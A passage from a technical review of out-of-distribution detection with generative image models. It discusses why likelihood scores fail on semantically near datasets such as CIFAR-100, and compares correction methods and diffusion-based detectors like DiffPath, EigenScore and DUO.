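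A better likelihood therefore needn't make a better detector, even if estimation error is the cause. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example using a mixture of Gaussians fitted to a classifier's internal features on ImageNet. As the mixture's covariance moved from the one measured on the data towards the identity matrix, the likelihood of ID test images fell, while the AUROC for OOD images rose steadily.

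## How much of the likelihood depends on what the image shows?

Fetaya, Jacobsen and Zemel (2019), in *Conditional Generative Models are not Robust*, treat −log₂ p(x) as the number of bits needed to store an image x, and work out how little of that total depends on the class of object in the picture. They consider a model p(x, y) of images together with their labels. On average, storing an image and its label costs

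E[−log₂ p(x, y)] = E[−log₂ p(x)] + E[−log₂ p(y | x)]

The first term is the information needed to describe the image, and the second is the extra information needed to specify the class to someone who already has the image.

A model that has not learned CIFAR-10's ten classes can give them equal probabilities, and identifying the right class then takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Fetaya and colleagues trained a version of PixelCNN++ that scored 3.05 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, which is about 9,370 bits per image. Ignoring the classes adds only 0.035% to that, or 0.0011 bits per dimension. A confident mistake adds more, for example 20 bits if the model gives the right class a probability of one in a million. Maximum likelihood training therefore rewards a model very little for learning the classes, and gives some reward for spreading probability across them when the class is unclear.

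This PixelCNN++ classified only 25% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. Adding a heavily weighted classification term to the training objective raised its accuracy to 86% but worsened its likelihood to 3.34 bits per dimension, about 890 extra bits per image.

Developers of generative models had already noticed that labels hardly affect likelihood. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) gave a model the ImageNet class of each image, which supplies only about 0.003 bits per colour value at 32 × 32 pixels. The likelihood barely changed, though the samples looked much better. A model in *PixelCNN++* (2017) that predicts each pixel from only a small neighbourhood around it reached 3.03 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, although its samples lacked global structure. For comparison, a diffusion model in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic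 Differential Equations* (2020) reached 3.05, and an improved version reached 2.99. That reduction is about 180 bits per image, some 55 times the most that a CIFAR-10 label could provide.

An image's content includes position, pose and surroundings as well as the class label. But even a 20-word caption, at roughly 10 bits a word, would come to 200 bits, or about 2% of the total.

### One image under ten labels

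A difference of a few bits is still enough for classification. A generative classifier computes p(x | y) for every label y and, if the classes are equally common, picks the label with the highest value. The chosen class has a probability of at least 1 − δ if its log-likelihood exceeds that of every other class by

log C + log((1 − δ)/δ)

where C is the number of classes. For ten classes and 99.999% confidence, this comes to about 20 bits, or 0.0065 bits per dimension. (The paper gives the gap as "about 6", which is the same quantity in base-10 logarithms.)

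Ordinary photographs differ from each other in likelihood by far more than the gap needed for near-certain classification. The main CIFAR-10 model in the 2019 experiments was a Glow flow with an extra classification term. It averaged 3.53 bits per dimension and classified 84% of test images correctly. Its detector accepted images that scored below 4.0 bits per dimension, which included 78.6% of real test images. The other 21.4% therefore scored at least 0.47 bits per dimension above the average, which is over 70 times the gap needed for classification.

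This variation doesn't hurt the classifier, which compares the same image under ten labels. The grass and sky contribute about the same amount to the log-likelihood under each label, so their contribution cancels. It doesn't cancel for a detector, because a detector compares one image with other images.

Fetaya and colleagues tested how sensitive the likelihood is to content by pairing images with a wrong label. The test is well controlled because the pixels stay the same and only the label changes. Even when the model classified an image correctly, its likelihood under a wrong label was too high for the detector to treat the pair as an outlier. For an image of average likelihood to cross the threshold, its log-likelihood would have to be about 1,440 bits lower under the wrong label, whereas a difference of 20 bits can be enough to classify an image as a cat rather than a truck with near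 certainty.

### Blends and borrowed backgrounds

A second experiment used images that show no real object at all. Fetaya and colleagues took pairs of images from different classes and blended them pixel by pixel:

x_α = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₀

As the blending weight α goes from 0 to 1, one image fades into the other. On MNIST, the likelihood fell as the blend moved away from the two real digits, and the probabilities of both classes dropped quickly. With 100 values of α sampled for each of 1,487 pairs, every blend passed the detector in only 0.5% of pairs.

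On CIFAR-10, every blend from the 1,179 pairs tested passed the threshold. Blends had slightly higher likelihoods on average than the real photographs, and the predicted class changed smoothly from one to the other. The threshold rejects 21% of real test images, so the pairs presumably came from images it accepts, since blends that were almost entirely one rejected photograph would otherwise have failed.

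Low-level statistics probably explain the high likelihoods. An even blend of two unrelated images has about half their variance, so the independent Gaussian from the previous section would give it a log-likelihood 768 nats higher than theirs, or 0.36 bits per dimension. The actual gain was much smaller, perhaps because a blend contains the edges of both images, which makes neighbouring pixels harder to predict.

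MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. In the third experiment, Fetaya and colleagues isolated one difference, the background, by replacing the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 images. This left the digits' own pixels as informative as before. They also made easier versions by blurring the backgrounds, and trained a model with an extra classification term on each version.

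| Training images | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on heavily blurred backgrounds | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp backgrounds | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but blends of two images had high likelihoods, just as on CIFAR-10. The failure can therefore occur even when the classifier is accurate and the classification problem is easy. At MNIST's standard size of 28 × 28 pixels, the sharp backgrounds add about 2,700 bits to the number needed to encode an image, while specifying the digit still takes at most 3.3 bits.

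Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference to entropy unrelated to the class. In MNIST, the class determines most of the image, so the average of a class's training images predicts most pixels well. In CIFAR-10, the class "cat" doesn't determine where the cat is, how it is sitting or what is behind it.

The blending result does not hold for every model. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with a diffusion model and 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, and the blends had lower likelihoods on average than the original photographs. However, a blend looks like a double exposure, with ghostly outlines and faded colours, so a model could give it a low likelihood without recognising what it shows. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal has no such traces, so this result does not show that the model would give it a low likelihood too.

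### What this predicts for near images

Suppose that a photograph from a new category has the same mix of backgrounds, lighting and textures as the training images. Its code length then varies as much as theirs does, and any unfamiliar content adds some number of bits, Δ. If code lengths are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the detector's AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The 2019 threshold implies a σ of about 0.59 bits per dimension, or 1,800 bits per image. A Δ of 20 bits would give an AUROC of 0.503. Reaching 0.9 would take about 3,300 bits, nearly a third of the cost of an average image under that model. The AUROC of 0.49 that Wang and colleagues measured for PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-100 is about what one would expect if Δ were small.

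However, the argument does not cap Δ at 20 bits. That figure is the gap between two labels for a familiar image, and a model could in principle assign thousands of bits to an animal it has never seen. The code-length split shows that training barely rewards learning to do so, so we can expect trained models to fail on near images, though likelihood does not mathematically require this failure.

The same reasoning suggests that likelihood should work only when σ is small, as with plain backgrounds and fixed lighting, or when Δ is large, as when the content determines most of the pixels. MNIST meets both conditions, since a shape that is not a digit has many strokes where the model predicts black. Photographs of identical parts against a plain surface might come close to these conditions too.

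Plain backgrounds are not enough for likelihood to detect unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images must also be about as complex as the familiar ones. Models trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST digits higher likelihood than clothing because the digits were simpler. Their backgrounds and textures took fewer bits to encode, and this reduction was larger than the number of bits their unfamiliar shapes added.

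### Do newer generative classifiers give content more weight?

The 2019 models were weak by current standards. Zimmermann and colleagues later trained a diffusion classifier only to maximise the likelihood of images given their labels, and it had both a good likelihood and an accuracy close to that of an ordinary classifier. This showed that good likelihood and good classification are compatible, which Fetaya and colleagues had doubted. However, small adversarial changes still fooled the diffusion classifier every time.

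| Model on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, likelihood training only | 3.05 | 25% |
| PixelCNN++, with weighted classification term | 3.34 | 86% |
| Glow, with weighted classification term | 3.53 | 84% |
| Diffusion classifier | 3.11 | 95% |

The diffusion classifier has a slightly worse likelihood than the PixelCNN++ in the top row, yet it classifies nearly all images correctly, while the PixelCNN++ gets only a quarter right. Bits per dimension therefore give almost no indication of how much a model has learned about what images show.

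Later work finds that generative classifiers can rely on content more than classifiers that predict labels directly. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared them with four such methods on five benchmarks where a misleading cue or a change of source can cause errors. In one, Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird. On the group of Waterbirds images with the lowest accuracy, the diffusion classifier got 79.4% right, compared with 32.9% for the best of the other methods. The generative approach also did best under shift on the other four benchmarks, though on CelebA it led by only half a percentage point.

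Their explanation is that an ordinary classifier can stop learning once a shortcut predicts the training labels, whereas a model of p(x | y) has to account for the whole image. Just adding a model of p(x) to an ordinary text classifier did not help, and its accuracy on comments from a minority group stayed at about 35%. The generative classifier, with the same architecture, reached 61% on those comments but did worse on comments overall.

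Li and colleagues also study a toy problem in which the same condition appears as in the MNIST experiments. They use linear discriminant analysis, which fits a Gaussian to each class. When features are independent within a class, it weights each one by the difference between the class means divided by the variance within a class. Suppose the real cue has means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Its weight is 2/0.0225, or about 89. A shortcut that equals +1 or −1 and agrees with the class 90% of the time gets a weight of 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4. If the standard deviation of the real cue rises to 0.6, its weight drops to about 5.6, only slightly more than the shortcut's. In their experiments, the generative method did worse than logistic regression at that level of variation. Generative classifiers give the most weight to whatever feature the class determines most consistently, and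 that feature is not always part of the object.

All of these tests use familiar classes in unfamiliar circumstances. They measure whether the classifier picks the right label, whereas a detector has to recognise when none of the labels fits.

Varying the score while keeping the model fixed gives more direct evidence about likelihood. A diffusion classifier adds up denoising errors over many levels of noise, and developers can choose how much each level counts. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) compares several weightings on ImageNet. DiT-XL classified 75.1% of images correctly when all levels counted equally, but only 66.3% with the weights that turn the sum into a bound on the log-likelihood. For SiT-XL, the figures were 68.5% and 63.2%. Weights that favour the noisiest levels did far worse, at 12.6% for DiT-XL.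 Evidence about the class is probably concentrated at intermediate levels, where the fine detail has gone but the outlines remain, and the likelihood gives these levels less weight than is best for classification.

Autoregressive models show a similar pattern. Modern ones predict tokens, each a code for a patch of the image, instead of pixel values. Sudakov and colleagues used a model that can predict an image's 256 tokens in any order, and measured how well each token identifies the class. Accuracy was highest for tokens predicted after about 70 others, then declined. They suggest that later tokens depend more on their visible neighbours, so predicting them is mostly the same local prediction that dominates likelihood in flows.

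With log-likelihoods averaged over 20 random orders, the largest model reached 81.3% on ImageNet, close to the 82.7% of DINOv2, a leading model trained without labels and then fitted with a simple classifier. On sketches of ImageNet objects, which keep the shapes but lose most of the texture, it scored 45.9%, compared with 35.4% for DINOv2. So at least one recent generative model can use shape very well when it compares labels.

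In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) studied a model that builds images from coarse to fine in 680 tokens. The first 55 tokens, about 8%, placed the right class among the top ten of 100 nearly as often as the full set did. The other 625 still count towards the likelihood and can be very unstable. Adding noise too faint to notice changed 69% of an image's tokens and visibly shifted its likelihood. Chen and colleagues suspect that maximum likelihood training leaves class information underused even in this model. They also did not find the robustness to distribution shift that others report for diffusion classifiers.

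Generating better images doesn't reliably improve a model's classification accuracy. In the comparison by Sudakov and colleagues, a larger version of LlamaGen, an autoregressive model, produced more realistic images than the smaller one but classified less accurately (55.9% versus 64.0%).

These models classify well, but their likelihood is still not a dependable detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also used its diffusion transformer, the same type of model as DiT-XL, as a detector, with the denoising loss as the score. It did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on the textures that the model often restores accurately.

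Even a likelihood that depended only on content could mislead a detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common and the model learns how frequent each breed is, any given dog is 100 times less likely than any given cat. The dog's negative log-likelihood is therefore 6.6 bits higher, and a detector would rate it as more unusual, although both animals are familiar.

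## Do corrected likelihoods and diffusion scores find semantically near images?

If low-level statistics make up most of an image's log-likelihood, a detector might do better by estimating their share separately and subtracting it. Several corrections do this or something similar. They fix much of the failure on SVHN, but most stay near chance on CIFAR-100.

### Corrections to the likelihood

Ren and colleagues, who blamed background pixels for the reversal, estimate the background's share with a second model. They train it on randomly perturbed copies of the training images and score an image by a log-ratio:

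r(x) = log p(x) − log p_bg(x)

An input with a high likelihood ratio is classified as in-distribution (ID). The perturbations are meant to damage objects more than backgrounds. If both models then give the background the same likelihood, the background term cancels in the ratio and only the semantic part remains. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) reports that a version built on the Glow flow, with CIFAR-10 as ID, had an AUROC of 0.064 for SVHN and 0.520 for CIFAR-100.

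Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed length of the image, c(x), in bits:

s(x) = −log₂ p(x) − c(x)

The compressor serves as a background model that needs no training. With Glow likelihoods, this score reached 0.950 on SVHN and 0.736 on CIFAR-100, the best near-OOD result of any correction in the same table. With a diffusion model's likelihoods, it reached only 0.519 on CIFAR-100. The score can also overcorrect. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) applied it to a flow trained on CelebA, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.728 to 0.224.

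The typicality test flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low:

s(x) = |−log p(x) − Ĥ|

Here Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. This score works for SVHN, whose likelihoods are too high as a group. It can't separate ID from OOD images when their likelihoods overlap, and it fails in a new way when the ID likelihoods vary widely. Bomatter and colleagues found that the images with the most anomalous scores in a mix of CIFAR-10 and SVHN were mostly plain CIFAR-10 photographs with flat backgrounds.

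Density of states extends the idea to several statistics. For a flow these are the log-likelihood and its two components, log b(f(x)) and log |det J(x)|. The method fits a one-dimensional density gₖ to each statistic Tₖ on training images and adds up the results:

s(x) = −Σₖ log gₖ(Tₖ(x))

Published results for this method differ greatly. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, Heng and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.995, while Bomatter and colleagues report 0.432. The underlying models differ, and the image preparation may too, so an AUROC from one paper is a poor guide to how the method will perform in another.

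Other corrections compare likelihoods from several models or several noise levels. The Watanabe–Akaike criterion (WAIC) averages the log-likelihood over an ensemble and subtracts the variance, on the theory that separately trained models disagree more about OOD images. Bomatter and colleagues trained five flows and found that the variances for CIFAR-10 and SVHN largely overlapped. Likelihood regret fine-tunes the model on a single test image and measures how much the image's likelihood rises.

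Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, get a background model without training a second one. A diffusion model's loss at low noise levels depends mostly on fine detail, so they subtract the loss over all levels from the loss over the low levels and treat a small result as OOD. This scored 0.964 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 1.000 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, but neither is a near pair. The paper also lists 0.941 for the uncorrected loss on SVHN, which is odd because its own curves show lower losses for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. The 0.941 would make sense if a low loss counted as a sign of OOD.

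### Testing the noise instead of the likelihood

*The Signal in the Noise* replaces the likelihood with a goodness-of-fit test on the noise that a continuous normalizing flow computes from an image. The flow uses a learned velocity field to map images to noise and back. If an image x is ID and the flow is accurate, the 3,072 entries of the noise z = f(x) should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so a single image provides a large enough sample for the test.

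The method checks the distribution of the entries with the Anderson–Darling statistic. With the entries sorted from smallest to largest and Φ the standard normal distribution function, it is

A = −D − (1/D) Σᵢ (2i − 1) [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

A large value of A means the entries have the wrong mean, spread or shape. To check for dependence between entries, the method computes the power spectrum of z, which records how strongly each frequency is present, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. Independent noise gives a ratio of 1, and repeating patterns raise it. The detector converts both statistics to quantiles on held-out ID images and uses the larger one as its score.

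In the independent Gaussian model, this test catches the house number made of +1s and −1s, which typicality misses. The Anderson–Darling statistic detects that the entries take only two values, and the spectrum shows that neighbouring entries tend to agree.

With CIFAR-10 as ID, the test reached an AUROC of 0.946 on SVHN, compared with 0.790 for typicality and 0.802 for density of states on the same flow. On CelebA it reached only 0.671. Bomatter and colleagues did not test CIFAR-100, but they did test CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, which the method detected with an average AUROC of 0.85. For JPEG compression, which leaves the object in place, the AUROC was 0.97. The score is probably still driven by low-level statistics, since it detects compression better than a change of subject from trucks and frogs to human faces. It also flags CIFAR-10 images with large flat patches,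 because the flow fails to turn those patches into proper noise.

### Why a good reconstruction proves little

Diffusion models offer other quantities to measure, most directly reconstruction error. DDPM-OOD adds noise to an image at several levels, has the model restore the image from each level, and compares the results with the original, both pixel by pixel and by the features that a separate trained network extracts. LMD hides part of the image and has the model fill it in.

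Javid and colleagues work out when the error comes out backwards. For noisy images xₜ = αₜx + βₜn, the denoiser with the lowest squared error outputs the average of all clean images that could have produced xₜ, weighted by their probability. Let D_p be the best denoiser for the ID distribution p and D_q the best one for an OOD distribution q. The detector has only D_p, but its error on an OOD image can be split using D_q:

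x − D_p(xₜ) = [x − D_q(xₜ)] + [D_q(xₜ) − D_p(xₜ)]

Given xₜ, the first bracket averages to zero over OOD images, because D_q(xₜ) is their average. The cross term therefore vanishes when both sides are squared and averaged. Subtracting the average error on ID images gives the gap between OOD and ID:

gap = {E_q‖x − D_q(xₜ)‖² − E_p‖x − D_p(xₜ)‖²} + E_q‖D_q(xₜ) − D_p(xₜ)‖²

The term in braces compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, each with its own ideal denoiser. Only the last term, the score mismatch, reflects whether the OOD images fit the ID model. It is never negative and equals (βₜ⁴/αₜ²) times the average squared difference between two scores, the gradients of the noisy images' log-densities, log pₜ and log qₜ. If OOD images are easy enough to denoise, the term in braces outweighs the mismatch and the OOD images get the lower error.

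To measure both terms, Javid and colleagues trained a denoiser on SVHN as a stand-in for D_q. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, SVHN was so much easier to denoise that the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the difference. Reconstruction error alone had AUROCs of 0.148 and 0.122 on these pairs.

When p and q are Gaussians with mean zero, the gap depends only on their covariances, which are low-level statistics. It is negative whenever q has no more variance than p in any direction and less in at least one. Reconstruction error therefore fails on low-contrast images much as likelihood does. At very heavy noise, the best denoiser returns the average training image whatever its input, so the score is the squared distance from that image.

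CIFAR-100 photographs are semantically near CIFAR-10 photographs and probably about as hard to denoise, so only the mismatch between denoisers is left to separate them. That mismatch may be small when both denoisers are trained on ordinary small photographs. Reconstruction error alone scored 0.601 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.524 with the datasets reversed.

### Two sheets and a plane between them

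In a toy example by Javid and colleagues, reconstruction fails even though the ID and OOD data are equally detailed. The ID data lie on two parallel sheets, and the OOD data lie on the plane halfway between them. All three surfaces vary in the same way along their length, so the ID and OOD data differ only in their position across the gap. An even blend of one image from each sheet would fall on the middle plane.

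If the sheets are at +1 and −1 and the added noise has standard deviation σ, the best ID denoiser predicts tanh(u/σ²) for a noisy position u. With little noise, the prediction is close to one of the sheets, which is right for ID points but wrong for OOD points. With heavy noise, u reveals little about which sheet a point came from, so the denoiser predicts a position near 0, where the OOD points are.

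The denoiser's uncertainty about the clean position, 1 − tanh²(u/σ²), is a better OOD score because it is highest for noisy points near the middle, where OOD points land more often than in-distribution points. Averaging these formulas over the noise gives the following values.

| Noise σ | ID error | OOD error | ID uncertainty | OOD uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
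| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

For ID points, average error and average uncertainty are equal because the denoiser's uncertainty is correctly calibrated. For OOD points they differ. The errors are in the wrong order by σ = 1, while the uncertainties stay in the right order throughout, although they are almost equal at σ = 3. Javid and colleagues prove that the order of the average uncertainties holds at every intermediate noise level in this model. They note that such an ordering needs further assumptions for other data.

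### DiffPath: the route to noise

DiffPath, the method of Heng and colleagues, follows an image on its way to noise. It uses one diffusion model for every detection task, and the model need not have been trained on the ID images. The steps are as follows:

1. Starting from the clean image, move towards noise along the model's deterministic path in ten steps.
2. At each step, record the model's noise prediction, which gives the direction of the path, and the change since the previous prediction, which approximates its curvature.
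3. Add up the entries of each record, their squares and their cubes, over the whole image and all steps. This reduces the image to six numbers.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the six numbers for ID training images, and flag test images where its density is low.

DiffPath is motivated by a theorem that expresses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions through the difference between their scores along the path. The theorem doesn't determine whether OOD images have larger or smaller values than ID images, so DiffPath fits a density instead of setting a one-sided threshold. A simpler version that used only the overall size of the curvature reached 0.965 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.091 for the diffusion model's likelihood. But it couldn't distinguish CIFAR-10 images from their photographic negatives (0.500), and using all six numbers raised this to 0.994.

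On CIFAR-100, DiffPath does little better than chance. Heng and colleagues report 0.590 with a model trained on CelebA, 0.580 with one trained on ImageNet, and 0.604 with one trained on CIFAR-10, the in-distribution data. A network with random weights scored 0.538, so even training on the in-distribution data helps very little here, probably because sums over the whole image discard where things are.

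### EigenScore: the range of possible clean images

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, measure the uncertainty that the two-sheet example brings out. Many clean images could lie behind a noisy one, and their covariance matrix describes how they differ. With noise added as xₜ = x + σₜn, this posterior covariance follows from the derivative of the best denoiser:

Cov[x | xₜ] = σₜ² ∇D(xₜ)

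If a small change to the noisy image in some direction produces a large change in the output, the clean image is uncertain in that direction. The matrix has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, so the method estimates only its three largest eigenvalues, which give the variance in the most uncertain directions. It starts from random directions v and repeatedly replaces each with

[D(xₜ + cv) − D(xₜ − cv)] / 2c

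for a small constant c, keeping the directions perpendicular to each other. Directions with high uncertainty grow fastest and soon dominate. The sum of the three eigenvalues, over 20 draws of noise at each noise level, is compared with its values on training images, and the standardised results add up to the score.

The theory behind the method is weaker than its results. Shoushtari and colleagues note that the ID denoiser has a larger error on OOD images than the best OOD denoiser would, and conclude that its error must be larger on OOD images than on ID images. That doesn't follow, because OOD images may be easier to denoise. Shoushtari and colleagues also argue that every eigenvalue of the covariance approaches σₜ² at high noise, but for Gaussian data with variance s², the eigenvalue is s²σₜ²/(s² + σₜ²), which approaches s². Their practical advice still holds, because at high noise the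 covariance approaches that of the training data whatever the input, so these noise levels don't help to separate images.

Shoushtari and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.884 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.652 for the reverse. They call the method unsupervised, but they chose noise levels and averaging rules separately for each pair of datasets, using validation sets that included 500 OOD images. This tuning makes a large difference for some pairs, such as CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where the AUROC was 0.700 with tuning and 0.448 with a fixed setting. The near-OOD result for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 depends less on tuning, since the same fixed setting still reached 0.869.

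### DUO: the sensitivity of internal features

Javid and colleagues move the measurement from the denoiser's output to a layer inside the network. A feature's sensitivity, meaning how fast it changes with the input, can separate ID from OOD inputs even when its value can't. Suppose a feature equals x for ID inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 2(x − 2) for OOD inputs spread evenly between 2 and 2.5. Its values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both cases, so they can't distinguish the two. But the feature changes twice as fast for OOD inputs, so its sensitivity separates them perfectly.

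Later layers can lose this signal. In the two-sheet model, flattening the denoiser's response around the middle plane can make its output more sensitive at ID points than at OOD points. This barely raises the training loss when the sheets are far apart relative to the noise, because noisy ID points rarely land near that plane. As with likelihood, good performance on ID data does little to constrain the model's behaviour elsewhere.

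DUO adds noise to the image and nudges the result in 32 random directions vⱼ. For each, it records the response of a chosen layer φ:

rⱼ = [φ(xₜ + δvⱼ, t) − φ(xₜ − δvⱼ, t)] / 2δ

It then sums the three largest eigenvalues of the responses' covariance. To choose the layer without OOD data, the method uses ID images that have been rotated or flipped upside down, and picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates them from the originals. It keeps the three noise levels at which the sensitivity is steadiest on ordinary ID images. The final score combines sensitivity with reconstruction error, both standardised on ID images:

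S(x) = γ · z_reconstruction + (1 − γ) · z_sensitivity

The weight γ also comes from ID images and their rotated copies. It is 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.32 for CIFAR-100, so sensitivity dominates. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, sensitivity alone gets 0.861, reconstruction alone 0.601 and the combination 0.876.

The choice of layer gives a hint about what the score responds to. On CIFAR-10, the chosen layer separates images from their rotated and flipped copies with an average AUROC of 0.87. These transformations preserve brightness, contrast and most of the texture, so the sensitivity must depend on larger-scale structure, such as the arrangement of the scene. Sensitivity to arrangement is different from recognising the object, which stays the same when the image is rotated or flipped.

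### How the methods compare

The table gives AUROCs from the comparison by Javid and colleagues, who used 500 ID and 500 OOD test images per pair. The table includes SVHN as an example of a far dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of states | 0.504 | – | 0.491 | – | 0.752 |
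| Typicality | 0.558 | – | 0.538 | – | 0.714 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.618 | 0.570 | 0.462 | 0.457 | 0.944 |
| LMD | 0.601 | 0.592 | 0.569 | 0.558 | 0.821 |
| DiffPath | 0.554 | 0.993 | 0.475 | 0.995 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.899 | 0.642 | 0.755 | 0.810 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.952 | 0.657 | 0.855 | 0.986 |

(The first dataset in each pair is ID, and a dash means no reported result.)

EigenScore and DUO are well ahead of the other methods on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but the table doesn't show which of the two is better. With 500 images from each dataset, sampling error alone is about ±0.02 at an AUROC of 0.88 and about ±0.03 at 0.65. The figures for the first five methods match those of Shoushtari and colleagues to three decimals wherever both papers report them, so the two papers effectively provide one set of measurements for those methods.

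The jump to 0.88 is also smaller than it appears in the table. Heng and colleagues list 0.830 on the same pair for an energy-based model, which learns a density only up to a constant factor, though the 0.830 may come from a different test set-up.

An AUROC of 0.88 still leaves many errors. If ID and OOD scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with that AUROC catches about half of the OOD images at a false positive rate of 5%. With an AUROC of 0.65, it catches about one in seven at the same false positive rate.

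The new scores are also uneven on images that look easy to detect. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CelebA's faces as OOD, DUO gets an AUROC of 0.544 and EigenScore 0.427, while DiffPath gets 0.887. With a model of human faces at 256 × 256 pixels, DUO detects animal faces with an AUROC of 0.999, but EigenScore gets only 0.532. So the covariance at the denoiser's output, which EigenScore uses, works on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 but gives almost no signal on human against animal faces, which have a similar layout and a different subject.

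### Why CIFAR-100 is the harder dataset to start from

The AUROC of the two best methods drops from about 0.88 to 0.65 when CIFAR-100 becomes the ID dataset. The images themselves can't explain the drop, because swapping the datasets only inverts the ideal score, p(x)/q(x), and leaves its AUROC unchanged. Reversing the sign of the CIFAR-10 model's score would even detect CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of about 0.88. But a developer who has only CIFAR-100 images can't build that detector or know whether a high or low score indicates an OOD image.

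Neither paper explains the drop. Part of it seems to be a general weakness of the model trained on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many images of each. DUO also does worse on SVHN and textures when trained on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 (0.839 versus 0.986 for SVHN, and 0.832 versus 0.947 for textures). Rotating and flipping the ID images raises DUO's sensitivity score by an average of 2.6 standard deviations for CIFAR-10 but only 1.3 for CIFAR-100. When the training images vary more, an unfamiliar image has to differ more from them to be detected.

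The rest may come from one dataset nearly containing the other. CIFAR-100 covers many animals and vehicles, so most CIFAR-10 photographs resemble something in it, but many CIFAR-100 categories have no counterpart in CIFAR-10. Javid and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings of simulated robots. One collection contained runs by a medium-skilled controller, and another contained a broader mix that included similar runs. A detector fitted to the medium runs detected the mix with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.99 on three robots, but when fitted to the mix, it detected the medium runs with AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.58.

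Choosing a better layer doesn't help DUO detect semantically near images. In a diagnostic version, Javid and colleagues used CelebA images to select the layer and noise levels. This raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CelebA from 0.544 to 0.769, but the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 0.657 to 0.645.

### Is DiffPath detecting TinyImageNet or its resizing?

DiffPath distinguishes TinyImageNet from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly but does barely better than chance on CIFAR-100, although both near datasets contain photographs of animals and everyday objects. It may be detecting traces of image resizing. TinyImageNet images were shrunk from 64 × 64 pixels to 32 × 32 for the test, while the CIFAR images were already that size.

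DiffPath is sensitive to how images are resized. Heng and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and CelebA with a 64 × 64 model. The AUROC was 0.999 when they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, which blurs them, and shrank the CelebA images. It fell to 0.502 when they first shrank CelebA to 32 × 32 and then enlarged both datasets, so nearly all of the apparent detection had come from the blur.

That experiment doesn't settle the TinyImageNet case, because those images were shrunk, not enlarged. Shrinking doesn't add the same blur, though some methods can leave other traces, such as unusually sharp edges. DiffPath's other results with CIFAR-10 as ID are mixed. Among datasets whose images start out larger than 32 × 32, it gets 0.885 on CelebA and 0.911 on the scenes in iSUN, but only 0.618 on those in LSUN. It gets 0.729 on SVHN, which needs no resizing. If resizing explains the TinyImageNet result,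 the effect must depend on how each dataset was resized. Alternatively, the photographs in TinyImageNet may differ from CIFAR's in colour or texture.

A direct test of the resizing explanation would process both datasets the same way, for instance by shrinking all images to 16 × 16 and enlarging them again. Neither Javid and colleagues nor Shoushtari and colleagues report such a test, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. But it casts some doubt on the TinyImageNet results of EigenScore and DUO, which are higher than their results on the other CIFAR dataset. The CIFAR pair is the better test of near-OOD detection because both datasets come in the same size and format.

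### No adversarial tests

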